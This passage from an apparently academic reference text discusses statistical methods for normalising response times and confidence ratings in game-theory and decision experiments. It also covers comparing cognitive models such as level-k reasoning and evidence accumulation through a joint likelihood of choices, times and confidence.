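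Psychologists sometimes remove such differences on purpose. *Age-related effects on a novel dual-task Stroop paradigm* reports an experiment on attention that used z-scores to adjust for the general slowing that comes with age. The normalised times showed no overall difference between older and younger adults, as one should expect when each person's scores average zero, but older adults slowed down more on certain trials with conflicting information. Normalised times from games could likewise show that level-2 players slow down more than level-1 players in particular games, but not that they are slower in general.

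Results may depend on how fast people are even after normalising. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* compares ways of scoring a test that infers attitudes from differences in response speed. The slowest tenth of people showed the largest effect when the score used raw or log times, and the smallest when it was divided by each person's standard deviation. The divided score performed best overall, but it may overcorrect for slowness.

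### Slow people win more, slow choices win less

Comparisons between people and comparisons within a person can give opposite results. In *Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking*, David Gill and Victoria Prowse analysed a beauty contest that 780 students played ten times in fixed groups of three. The student whose choice was closest to 70% of the group's average won $6, and everyone saw the three choices after each round. Students had 90 seconds to choose and took 27 seconds on average.

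Gill and Prowse first compared students with different average response times. They then compared rounds in which the same student faced the same situation but took more or less time than usual. They defined a situation by the result of the previous round, including whether the student had won and whether their number was the highest, middle or lowest.

| Effect of one extra minute | Between students | Within a student, same situation |
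|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | +6.0 percentage points | −5.9 percentage points |
| Earnings per round | +38 cents | −27 cents (marginally significant) |
| Number chosen | −2.0 | +1.0 (not significant) |

Students who usually thought for longer won more often, but individual students won less often when they thought for longer than they usually did. A full minute is a large difference in this experiment. A more typical difference of 20 seconds goes with a chance of winning that is about 2 percentage points higher between students and about 2 points lower within students. The within-student estimate is less certain, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

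An example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose Ann wins 40% of easy rounds, taking 10 seconds each, and 30% of hard rounds, taking 20 seconds each. Bea wins 50% of easy rounds, taking 30 seconds each, and 40% of hard rounds, taking 40 seconds each. Bea is slower and wins more, perhaps because she reasons further, but both win less in the rounds that take them longer. After normalising, only the negative relationship remains. Pooling the raw times gives a positive relationship of 0.2 percentage points per second, although each person's chance of winning falls by one point per second.

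Gill and Prowse also think differences in difficulty explain the result within students. When each step of reasoning is harder, a student may take longer and still complete fewer steps. They warn that making students decide faster would not necessarily improve their play, because the difficulty of the decision may cause both the extra time and the worse play.

The higher-level students in this experiment took about 3 seconds longer than the others, which fits the step-counting account. But the students got feedback after every round, so only the first round was initial play.

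In *A Comment on the "Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking"*, Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and largely reproduced the results. But when they divided the students into quick and slow groups, they found no difference in the numbers chosen. This weakens the claim that slower students choose lower numbers but doesn't refute it, because dividing people into two groups ignores differences within each group and makes a small effect harder to detect.

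The same data also show that dividing by the standard deviation can hide differences in how much people's response times change between situations. Gill and Prowse estimated that there were two types of student. About 63% took 1.3 seconds longer for every extra second that a situation took students on average, while the other 37% took only 0.17 seconds longer. In seconds, the first group was about eight times as responsive. But their times also varied about four times as much for other reasons, so in standard deviations they were only about twice as responsive.

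### People who are always 100% sure

If someone reports 100% confidence in all 20 games, their standard deviation is zero, so computing their z-scores would mean dividing by zero. The researcher can leave this person out or give them a score of zero in every game. Zhu and colleagues don't mention such cases when they describe their procedure.

The choice between excluding players whose ratings never vary and giving them zeros matters because a theory may predict constant ratings. A level-1 player, for example, is always sure because they never consider the opponent's incentives. Excluding such players removes the most confident type from the data, while giving them zeros treats their confidence as average. However, someone who drags the slider to the end every time to finish sooner would give the same ratings, and no method of normalising can distinguish the two.

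A person who reports 100% in 19 of 20 games and a lower number in the other causes a different problem. Their z-score is 0.22 in each of the 19 games and −4.25 in the other, whether the lower rating was 99% or 0%. If 40 people played that game, this person would lower its average z-score by about 0.11, but the median would hardly change. Researchers can check whether such people affect the results by repeating the analysis with the raw ratings.

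### Twenty games per person

A person's z-scores also depend on which games they played. Suppose everyone takes 10 seconds in easy games and 20 seconds in hard ones. Someone who plays eight hard games and twelve easy ones gets a z-score of 1.19 for each hard game, while someone who plays twelve hard games and eight easy ones gets only 0.80, because their average time is higher and 20 seconds is closer to it. If each of the 20 games is equally likely to be hard or easy, about a quarter of people will get eight or fewer hard ones.

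Zhu and colleagues assigned the games at random, so these errors aren't biased towards any particular game and partly cancel out across each game's players. Without random assignment, normalising could hide a real difference. If one group played only hard games and another only easy ones, both groups' scores would average zero.

The standard deviation is imprecise when it is estimated from only a few games. If log times follow a normal distribution, an estimate from 20 games has a standard error of about 16%, compared with about 50% for three games. Unequal numbers of games therefore make some people's scores much less reliable than others'. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by excluding everyone with incomplete data, including the 227 people who dropped out of the main experiment. This could introduce bias if the people who dropped out were those who found the games hardest.

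People may also get faster with practice. If everyone plays the games in the same order, the early ones will seem more complex than they are. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order for each person, which prevents this, but practice still adds noise. Practice also increases each person's standard deviation, which makes the differences between games look smaller.

A constant average time doesn't rule out practice effects. In Gill and Prowse's data, the average stayed within about a second of 27 seconds in all ten rounds, yet Fallucchi and colleagues found that most students got faster. For example, if 60% of students sped up by 4 seconds and 40% slowed down by 6 seconds, the average would stay the same. Subtracting the average time for each round would not remove either trend. Gill and Prowse therefore also fitted a separate trend for each student. This increased the drop in the chance of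 winning for a student who took an extra minute from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points.

### Other ways to adjust for the person

This is how several methods would score the two people from the earlier example:

| Method | Person who takes 4, 8 and 16 s | Person who takes 10, 20 and 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| z-score of log times | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Log time minus own average | −0.69, 0, 0.69 | −0.69, 0, 0.69 |
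| Rank among own times | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Time divided by time on a simple question, if both take 2 s on it | 2, 4, 8 | 5, 10, 20 |
| The same, if they take 2 s and 5 s on it | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |

A regression with fixed effects jointly estimates a constant for each person and a constant for each game. It therefore adjusts for which games a person played as well as for their speed. In the example of easy and hard games, it would correctly find that hard games take twice as long, however many of each a person played. It still discards differences in people's overall speed when it estimates the constants for the games.

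Gill and Prowse used this method to measure the complexity of the eleven situations in their experiment. They included a constant for each person because slower students may end up in some situations more often than faster students do. Students took longest, about 30 seconds, after winning with the middle number. They took 15 seconds after a round in which all three had chosen zero, the equilibrium, and 25 to 28 seconds in the other nine situations.

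Researchers can rank each person's times from fastest to slowest. In the phone call example, the 256 seconds would rank fourth, and the other three times would keep their ranks. Schotter and Trevino used a simple version of this method when they estimated a student's threshold from the signal that took the student longest. The disadvantage is that a one-second difference can count as much as a one-minute difference.

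*Time is Knowledge (2024)*, a study of what response times reveal about survey answers, describes dividing each person's time by the time they take on a baseline question. This removes differences in general speed without forcing everyone to have the same average. If both people in the table take 2 seconds on the baseline question, the second person's longer times in the games probably come from the games themselves, but if that person takes 5 seconds on it, they may just be slow. The result depends on which baseline question is used, though, and a momentary distraction while answering it would affect all of the person's scores.

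*Hierarchical models.* *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* (2021) models each response time as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the person, an effect of the condition on that person, and noise. The model estimates the differences between people instead of discarding them. It also gives less weight to the averages of people with few answers. Suppose people's true average log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's log times vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.7. After 20 games, a person's estimate is 91% their own average and 9% the overall average. After three games, the weights are 60% and 40%.

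The distribution that the model assumes for differences between people also matters. A normal distribution puts most people near the middle, whereas a population of two types could have two peaks and few people in between. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann recommend hierarchical models with latent classes, which assume that people belong to a few groups and estimate who belongs to which. These models can also include choices and confidence.

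### Two crowds with the same average confidence

Averaging across people can hide different types of player even without normalisation. In the earlier game, 73.1% chose A, which could be because everybody was equally noisy or because 46.2% were experts who always chose A and the other 53.8% tossed a coin.

Suppose that everyone knows how likely they are to be right. In the noisy crowd, everybody reports 73.1%. In the mixed crowd, the experts report 100% and the coin-tossers report 50%, so the average is 46.2 + 26.9 = 73.1%. The two averages must match because well-calibrated people's average confidence equals the share who choose the better action, which is the same in both crowds.

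The crowds differ if the researcher looks separately at those who chose A and those who chose B. In the mixed crowd, the A choices come from the 46.2% who are experts and from half of the coin-tossers, another 26.9%. Their average confidence is

(46.2 × 100% + 26.9 × 50%) / 73.1 = 81.6%.

Everyone who chose B tossed a coin, so the average there is 50%.

| | Everyone equally noisy | Experts and coin-tossers |
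|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of all players | 73% | 73% |
| Average among those who chose A | 73% | 82% |
| Average among those who chose B | 73% | 50% |

Average confidence can differ between those who choose A and those who choose B even without two types of players. The figures for the noisy crowd assume that everyone reports the same confidence, but equally able players can see evidence of different strengths. Suppose each player sees one noisy piece of evidence, which favours A by 0.616 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses the action it favours. Again 73.1% choose A. If players know how reliable such evidence is, those with stronger evidence will be more confident, and stronger evidence is more often right. Average confidence is then about 76% among those who choose A and 66% among those who choose B.

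That gap is about 9 percentage points, compared with 32 in the mixed crowd. A researcher therefore has to consider the size of the gap, and preferably the individual ratings too. Those ratings should cluster at 50% and 100% in the mixed crowd, but be spread out in this noisy crowd, with many close to 50%.

Normalising within persons could make this test impossible. If the experts report 100% in every game and the coin-tossers report 50%, each person's standard deviation is zero and their z-scores are undefined. Setting all the scores to zero would give A and B choices the same average. Normalising is less harmful if the same person is an expert in some games and a coin-tosser in others. If everyone understands 46.2% of their games and guesses in the rest, their z-scores are about 1.08 when they understand and −0.93 when they guess. In a game that 46.2% of its players understand, the average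 score is then 0.34 for A choices and −0.93 for B choices.

Averaging can distort response times as well. Suppose guessers take 5 seconds and everyone else takes 40. The median is then 5 seconds in a game where 55% of players guess and 40 seconds in a game where 45% do. The means, 20.75 and 24.25 seconds, better reflect how little the two games differ, but no player took close to either time.

### How reliable is an average of 40 answers?

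With only 40 players, a game's average confidence also depends on who happened to play it. Within-person z-scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so an average of 40 has a standard error of about 1/√40, or 0.16. Even if the games did not differ, 500 such averages would run from about −0.5 to 0.5. Zhu and colleagues' plot for the follow-up covers only about −0.75 to 0.75.

The reliability of a game-level measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between games rather than from chance. If games account for a share ρ of the variation in single answers, and n people play each game, then

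reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Low reliability weakens correlations. The complexity index comes from the payoffs, so it does not depend on who played the games in the follow-up. To estimate how strongly it would correlate with perfectly measured averages, we can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. For the correlation of 0.24 between complexity and cognitive uncertainty, this gives:

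| Share of variation in single ratings that comes from the game | Reliability with 40 players | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Noise could therefore have hidden part of the relationship, but probably not most of it. Even with a reliability of 0.45, the index would account for only 13% of the real differences between games.

A researcher can estimate the reliability by randomly splitting each game's players into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across games. If the correlation is 0.51, the formula with n = 2 gives a reliability of 0.68 for the whole group. Zhu and colleagues' public data would allow this for both measures, and it would be worth doing before comparing them, since one may correlate more strongly with complexity just because it is less noisy. Using medians for response times adds to the problem.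 When scores are normally distributed, the median of 39 is only about as precise as the mean of 25.

Averaging also makes relationships look stronger than they are for single decisions, because it removes much of the variation between players. Under any of the three assumptions in the table, the complexity index would account for less than 1% of the variation in single normalised ratings, so it would be of very little use for predicting how sure a particular player was.

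### Across games and within a person

Suppose people take longer and are less confident in complex games on average. It doesn't follow that the same people do both. *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals* found that response times followed two different trends across conditions, which divided the participants into two subgroups. Something similar could happen with two measures. In this example, half of the players are of each type:

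| | Simple game | Complex game |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 s, 90% sure | 20 s, 90% sure |
| Type 2 | 10 s, 90% sure | 10 s, 70% sure |
| Average | 10 s, 90% sure | 15 s, 80% sure |

In the complex game, type 1 players take longer but stay just as confident, while type 2 players become less confident in the same amount of time. Type 1 players may use the extra time to solve the game, and type 2 players may notice that it is difficult but not try any harder. Time and confidence are unrelated within each person, because one of the two never changes, and among players of the complex game the slower ones are more confident. Yet the averages across both types suggest that people who take longer become less sure.

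The example is extreme, but some players may well resemble type 2, because Gill and Prowse's second type of student hardly adjusted their response times to the situation. An experimenter can check this by calculating the correlation between time and confidence separately for each person. With 20 games each, these correlations have a standard error of about 0.23, which is too large to classify individuals. Their average over the 1,008 people in Zhu and colleagues' follow-up would have a standard error of less than 0.01.

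The order of the games could affect this average too. If people speed up and become more confident with practice, their slower choices will also be their less confident ones, even if the game affects neither measure. The experimenter should therefore adjust both measures for the game's position in the sequence. Subtracting each game's average as well would show whether people are less confident when they take longer than their own usual pace and the game's average would predict.

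## Comparing models on choices, times and confidence together

A researcher who has choices, response times and confidence ratings from the same games can look for a model that fits all three. Some economists doubt that times and ratings can count as evidence about an economic model.

### The case for ignoring everything but choices

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is mainly about brain research and psychology, but its argument also applies to response times and confidence. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, divide the argument into two parts. The first is that economic models exist to explain choices, so other data can neither confirm nor contradict them. The second is that choices can separate any two models that predict different choices, and an economist has no reason to care which model is right if both predict the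 same ones.

Most of the models in this reference make no prediction about response times. Long response times therefore cannot contradict quantal response equilibrium, for example, until someone adds an assumption linking the model to time.

The second part is harder to apply. The noisy crowd and the crowd of experts and coin-tossers choose A equally often in one game, but would differ in a second game where A pays more. Gul and Pesendorfer would advise running the second game. But a researcher may want to predict choices in the second game before anyone plays it, and confidence ratings from the first game could show which prediction to trust. The ratings would then be useful even to an economist interested only in choices.

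Gul and Pesendorfer also write that a person's risk aversion "can only be revealed through choice behavior" (quoted in the blog post *The Case For Mindless Economics, 10 years on*, 2015). Konovalov and Krajbich provide a partial counterexample. They used response times to rank people who had all refused the same gamble, but they still relied on those people's other choices to check the ranking.

Caplin and Dean treat the two arguments as a test that any use of other data should pass. Researchers should build a model that includes the new data and explain what the data are for. Their example is a shopper who looks at options one at a time and takes the best one seen so far. Final choices can never contradict this model, because a shopper who picks a worse option may not have noticed the better one. But a record of provisional choices can contradict it, because under the model someone who switches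 from y to x must know about both and prefer x, and so should never switch back to y.

Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, replies that standard economics is incomplete without such evidence, because parts of it have content that no choice procedure can reveal.

Spiliopoulos and Ortmann argue that a model of the process behind a choice is easier to refute than a model of choices alone, because it can fail on either choices or response times. The additional test matters most when a researcher cannot collect enough choices from each person to tell the models apart. When they reviewed the field, few studies had used response times in this way. Of the 52 studies of response times in games that they found, 48% relied on the contrast between a fast intuitive system and a slow deliberate one, and only 15% used models of step-by-step strategic reasoning.

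### What a failed prediction refutes

Level-k alone does not predict response times. The prediction that higher-level players are slower also requires the assumption that steps of reasoning take time and that their times add up. If higher-level players turn out not to be slower, either level-k or the assumption about timing could be wrong.

The more the researcher trusted the linking assumption beforehand, the more the failure counts against level-k. Suppose the researcher gave level-k a 50% chance of being right and the linking assumption an 80% chance, independently. If both are right, the predicted times appear nine times in ten. If either is wrong, they appear three times in ten by luck. When the predicted times don't appear, the probability of level-k falls from 50% to 24%. If the researcher had given the linking assumption only a 50% chance, it would fall only to 36%.

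It helps to test the linking assumption first in games where the strategic model is not in doubt. In the EXTR variant of the 11–20 game, the finding that response times did not rise with level was informative because the same students had taken longer at higher levels in two other variants. It also helps to specify the assumption before collecting data, because a researcher who can decide afterwards that valuable steps are faster, or that some players skipped steps, can reconcile level-k with almost any response times.

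### Fast or slow, sure or unsure

A choice can be fast or slow, and the player can be sure or unsure of it. The table shows how each account could explain the four combinations.

| | Step counting | Evidence accumulation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and sure | Few steps, and the player sees no need for more | A large gap between the actions | Only if the player overstates their confidence |
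| Fast and unsure | The player stopped early and knows it | A low threshold | The usual pattern |
| Slow and sure | Many steps, all completed | A high threshold | Not expected |
| Slow and unsure | Many steps, but the player doubts one of them | A small gap between the actions | The player tried to solve the game, gave up and guessed |

The entries for step counting are the least certain, because the theory does not explain confidence. A player who has taken three steps of reasoning may be confident because they have thought the game through, or less confident because each step was another chance to make a mistake.

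Slow, unsure choices are the least useful for telling the three accounts apart, since all of them can easily explain such choices. Slow, sure choices are more useful because they rule out most guessing and because accumulation predicts that slower choices will be less confident if the threshold stays the same. But a more cautious player can be both slower and surer. By the earlier formula for confidence, a balance of evidence of 1 after one second makes a player 76% sure, while a balance of 3 after four seconds makes them 91% sure. Comparing the same person's choices in different games removes differences in caution between people, but not changes in one person's caution.

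A single choice therefore says little. The accounts differ more clearly in which games should be slow and which should leave players unsure.

### One likelihood for three measures

In 2009, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner proposed a way to compare such predictions, called multiple-measure maximum likelihood. It calculates how probable one person's choices, times and ratings are under each model, and multiplies the three results:

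L = ∏ⱼ C(nⱼ, mⱼ) (1 − ε)^mⱼ ε^(nⱼ − mⱼ) × ∏ᵢ N(Tᵢ; μ_T + R_T tᵢ, σ_T) × ∏ᵢ N(Cᵢ; μ_C + R_C cᵢ, σ_C)

The first term is for choices. The person plays nⱼ games of type j and in mⱼ of them picks the action the model predicts. The model allows an error with probability ε, and C(nⱼ, mⱼ) is the number of ways mⱼ correct predictions can fall among nⱼ games.

The other two terms are for the logarithm of the response time, Tᵢ, and the confidence rating, Cᵢ, in game i. N(x; m, s) is the height at x of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The person has an average log time μ_T and an average confidence μ_C, and the contrasts tᵢ and cᵢ represent the model's predictions of which games should lie above or below these averages. If the contrasts run from −0.5 to 0.5, R_T is the difference in log time between the games that should be slowest and those that should be fastest. The data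 determine the size of R_T and R_C, but neither may be negative, so a difference in the wrong direction does not improve a model's fit.

Psychologists have used the method mainly for decisions without an opponent. Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, applied it to the rule of choosing whichever option one recognises. Many choices match this rule, but people who use other information may happen to make the same choices. Response times and confidence can help to identify these people.

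Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, compared models that resemble step counting and closeness. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts of known reliability. Some models work through the forecasts one at a time and predict longer times when a decision needs more mental operations. A competing network model weighs all the forecasts at once. It predicts longer times when the network needs more rounds to settle, and higher confidence when one stock ends up with much more support than the other. In this model, extra information can speed up a decision if it agrees with the rest. The network model best described most participants, whether the researchers had told them to decide intuitively or to take their time.

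### Two players in eight games

An invented example shows how the method would work in games. Carl and Dora each play eight games. In four of them, the player has a dominant strategy and can find it in one step. In the other four, only the opponent has one, so the player has to work out what the opponent will do and then respond. In each group, the better action has a much higher payoff in two games and a slightly higher payoff in the other two. To keep the example short, Carl and Dora give the same confidence ratings.

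| Type of game | Carl's times | Dora's times | Confidence of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, large gap | 8 s, 12 s | 10 s, 8 s | 95%, 80% |
| One step, small gap | 14 s, 20 s | 14 s, 12 s | 75%, 65% |
| Two steps, large gap | 10 s, 14 s | 18 s, 14 s | 90%, 75% |
| Two steps, small gap | 16 s, 24 s | 24 s, 20 s | 70%, 50% |

The two rival models, step counting and closeness, predict the same choice in every game. Carl and Dora each make that choice in seven of the eight games, so the choice term is 0.098 under both models and cannot distinguish between them.

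For step counting, the contrast for time is 0.5 in two-step games and −0.5 in one-step games. The signs are reversed for confidence, on the assumption that every step is another chance to make a mistake. For closeness, the contrast for time is 0.5 when the gap is small and −0.5 when it is large, again with the signs reversed for confidence.

With closeness, the best-fitting times for Carl are 10.8 seconds in large-gap games and 18.1 seconds in small-gap games, and his actual log times vary around these with a standard deviation of 0.208. With step counting, the best-fitting times are 12.8 and 15.2 seconds, and the standard deviation is 0.321. When each model has its best-fitting values, the ratio of their likelihoods is the ratio of these standard deviations raised to the power of the number of games. Carl's times are therefore (0.321/0.208)⁸, or about 33, times as likely under closeness.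 The same calculation gives the other results:

| Evidence from | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Even | Even |
| Times | 33 to 1 for closeness | 20 to 1 for step counting |
| Confidence | 21 to 1 for closeness | 21 to 1 for closeness |
| All three | About 690 to 1 for closeness | 1.06 to 1 for closeness |

Carl's result looks decisive. Dora's times and ratings are each quite informative but favour different models, so her overall result looks as though eight games were too few. A third model, in which time depends on steps and confidence depends on the gap, is about 20 times as likely as either rival and has no more parameters. (A researcher who thought of it only after seeing Dora's data would need new data to test it.) Researchers should therefore report the result for each measure as well as the total.

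Dora's results also show that the formula gives choices no special status. Suppose one model predicted seven of a person's eight choices and another predicted five. The choices would favour the first model by about 10 to 1, but Dora's times or ratings alone could outweigh that. An economist who mainly wants to predict choices may object to this, and could instead use times and confidence only to compare models that predict choices about equally well.

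Extra parameters need a penalty, because they improve the fit even when they describe only noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common penalty, requires each extra parameter to multiply the likelihood by at least the square root of the number of observations. Carl has 24 observations, so the factor is 4.9. A model in which he guesses has three fewer parameters than closeness, because it fixes ε at one half and has no R_T or R_C. To justify the three extra parameters, closeness has to make his data about 118 (4.9³) times as likely as guessing does, and it makes them about 16,000 times as likely. The penalty doesn't affect the comparison between step counting and closeness, since each has seven parameters.

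### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the terms for time and confidence is correct only if a person's response times and confidence ratings are independent once the model's predictions are taken into account. But people seem to base their confidence partly on how long they took, so the formula can count a single delay as two pieces of evidence.

Carl's data have this problem. Within each type of game, he is less sure in the game that took him longer. After we remove what closeness predicts, the correlation between his log times and his ratings is −0.97. If both models allow for such a correlation, the odds in favour of closeness fall from about 690 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Carl's times alone gave 33 to 1, so his ratings add no support for closeness.

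A researcher can avoid double counting by splitting the likelihood differently:

P(choice) × P(time, given the choice) × P(confidence, given the choice and the time).

The last term measures only what the confidence ratings add once the response time is known. It also allows a stricter test of evidence accumulation. If players don't know how hard a decision is, the model predicts how much confidence should fall with each extra second at a given balance of evidence. A model with separate contrasts for time and confidence doesn't predict this.

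### When confidence broke a tie

The clearest examples of response times and confidence helping to tell models apart come from outside matrix games. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, had 17 people drive in a simulator and turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The car was 70 or 90 metres away and would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. Drivers pressed a button as soon as they had decided whether to go or wait, and after the turn they rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.

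The researchers compared two evidence accumulation models. One has a single balance of evidence between going and waiting, as in the drift diffusion model. The other has two separate accumulators that race each other. The models fitted choices and times about equally well, with errors of 1.53 for the single balance and 1.45 for the race, which had ten parameters instead of seven. Bontje and Zgonnikov then kept those parameters fixed and used each model to predict the ratings. These were the errors, in points on the five-point scale:

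| When the driver's confidence is settled | Single balance | Race |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of the decision | 0.403 | 0.258 |
| One second later, after more evidence | 0.107 | 0.274 |

The single-balance model with an extra second of evidence clearly did best. But if confidence is settled at the moment of the decision, the race model does better. Which model the ratings favor therefore depends on when confidence is assumed to form. The race model also required the assumption that drivers judge their confidence by the evidence for the option they rejected.

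Fitting choices and times before confidence ensures that matching the ratings doesn't worsen the fit to the choices and times. But, as Bontje and Zgonnikov acknowledge, other parameter values might have fitted all the data better. The confidence test was also less demanding than it looks, because the errors appear to refer to average ratings. There were only eight of these, one for each decision in each of the four traffic situations, and each model had four adjustable parameters to fit them.

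The drivers also made slow and sure choices without any steps of reasoning. When they decided to go, they took longer but were more confident if the gap was larger. Both models explain the longer times by a threshold that falls as the car approaches, so drivers with more room can wait for more evidence. Across all decisions, drivers still tended to be less confident when they took longer (correlation −0.27). A player's caution could likewise vary from game to game, so slow and sure choices in a game would not prove that the player had taken many steps of reasoning.

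### When slow, unsure choices had two explanations

*Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) also studied decisions without an opponent. Its 54 participants each made 450 quick choices between two job candidates scored from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes. When there were three attributes, the first, second and third were weighted 3:2:1.

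A person could calculate a weighted average for each candidate, or pick one attribute at random, more often an important one, and compare the candidates on that alone. Over many choices, the second method appears to give each attribute about the right weight, so it looks like averaging. Atun and colleagues added a rule for skipping attributes on which the candidates are too similar, which makes the method more accurate. They fitted both models to the choices of participants who seemed to use averages. With three attributes, the average BIC was 115.8 for averaging and 120.1 for the single-attribute model, where lower is better. The scores varied between people by more than 20 points, so one could not tell from the choices which method a particular person used.

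Times could separate the methods because the researchers could compare pairs of candidates like these:

| | Large differences | Small differences |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Second candidate | 2, 8, 6 | 4, 6, 2 |

The first candidate's weighted average is a third of a point higher in both pairs, so someone who calculates averages should take about equally long over each. Someone who looks at one attribute sees a difference of 4 or 6 points in the first pair but 0 or 2 in the second, and so should be faster on the first. In simulations with three attributes, the correlation between time and the spread of the differences was −0.18 for the single-attribute method and 0.01 for averaging. Among participants whose accuracy was compatible with both methods, the average correlations were 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five attributes. Confidence also fit the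 single-attribute method poorly, because it fell as the differences became more spread out, when the method should have made people more confident.

Other participants, 17 to 20 of the 54, mostly followed the most important attribute. They were slower and less sure when the weighted average favoured the other candidate, which suggests that they had noticed the other attributes even though they did not follow them. However, the weighted average is more likely to favour the other candidate when the difference on the most important attribute is small, and a small difference would by itself make people slower and less sure. Atun and colleagues adjusted for the size of that difference, and the conflict between attributes still had a clear effect on both response time and confidence.

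The same problem can easily arise in games. If players are slow and unsure when level 1 and level 2 recommend different actions, they may have noticed the conflict, or the level-1 gap may simply be smaller in those games. Recording both time and confidence does not separate these explanations, because each predicts slower, less confident choices. The researcher has to vary the gap separately from the conflict, or at least adjust for the gap.

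### Choosing games and predicting new ones

An experimenter can plan for such comparisons when choosing the games. In *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011) recommend calculating every model's predictions for all three measures beforehand and choosing the tasks on which they differ most on average. In the example of Carl and Dora, their method would rule out a set of games in which every two-step game also had a small gap, because step counting and closeness would have identical contrasts and could not be told apart however many players took part.

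Even with well-chosen games, a model may fit only the data used to estimate its parameters. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic and found that most had not tested their models on new data. With three measures, a model has more ways to fit noise, so it is more important to calculate its likelihood on games that were not used to fit it.

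Spiliopoulos and Ortmann suggest a harder test, in which a model has to predict choices from times and times from choices. Zhu and colleagues' complexity index, which they built without times or ratings, was a step toward such a test.

Gul and Pesendorfer would probably be most persuaded by evidence that adding times and confidence improves predictions of choices in new games. Researchers cannot assume that it will. In Schotter and Trevino's experiment, early response times predicted students' later thresholds less accurately than their early choices did. Any improvement should be compared with what researchers would gain by using the same money and laboratory time to collect more choices. Times cost almost nothing to record in a computerised experiment, so even a small improvement would justify recording them. Confidence ratings take up time that players could have spent on more games, so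 they have to improve predictions more.
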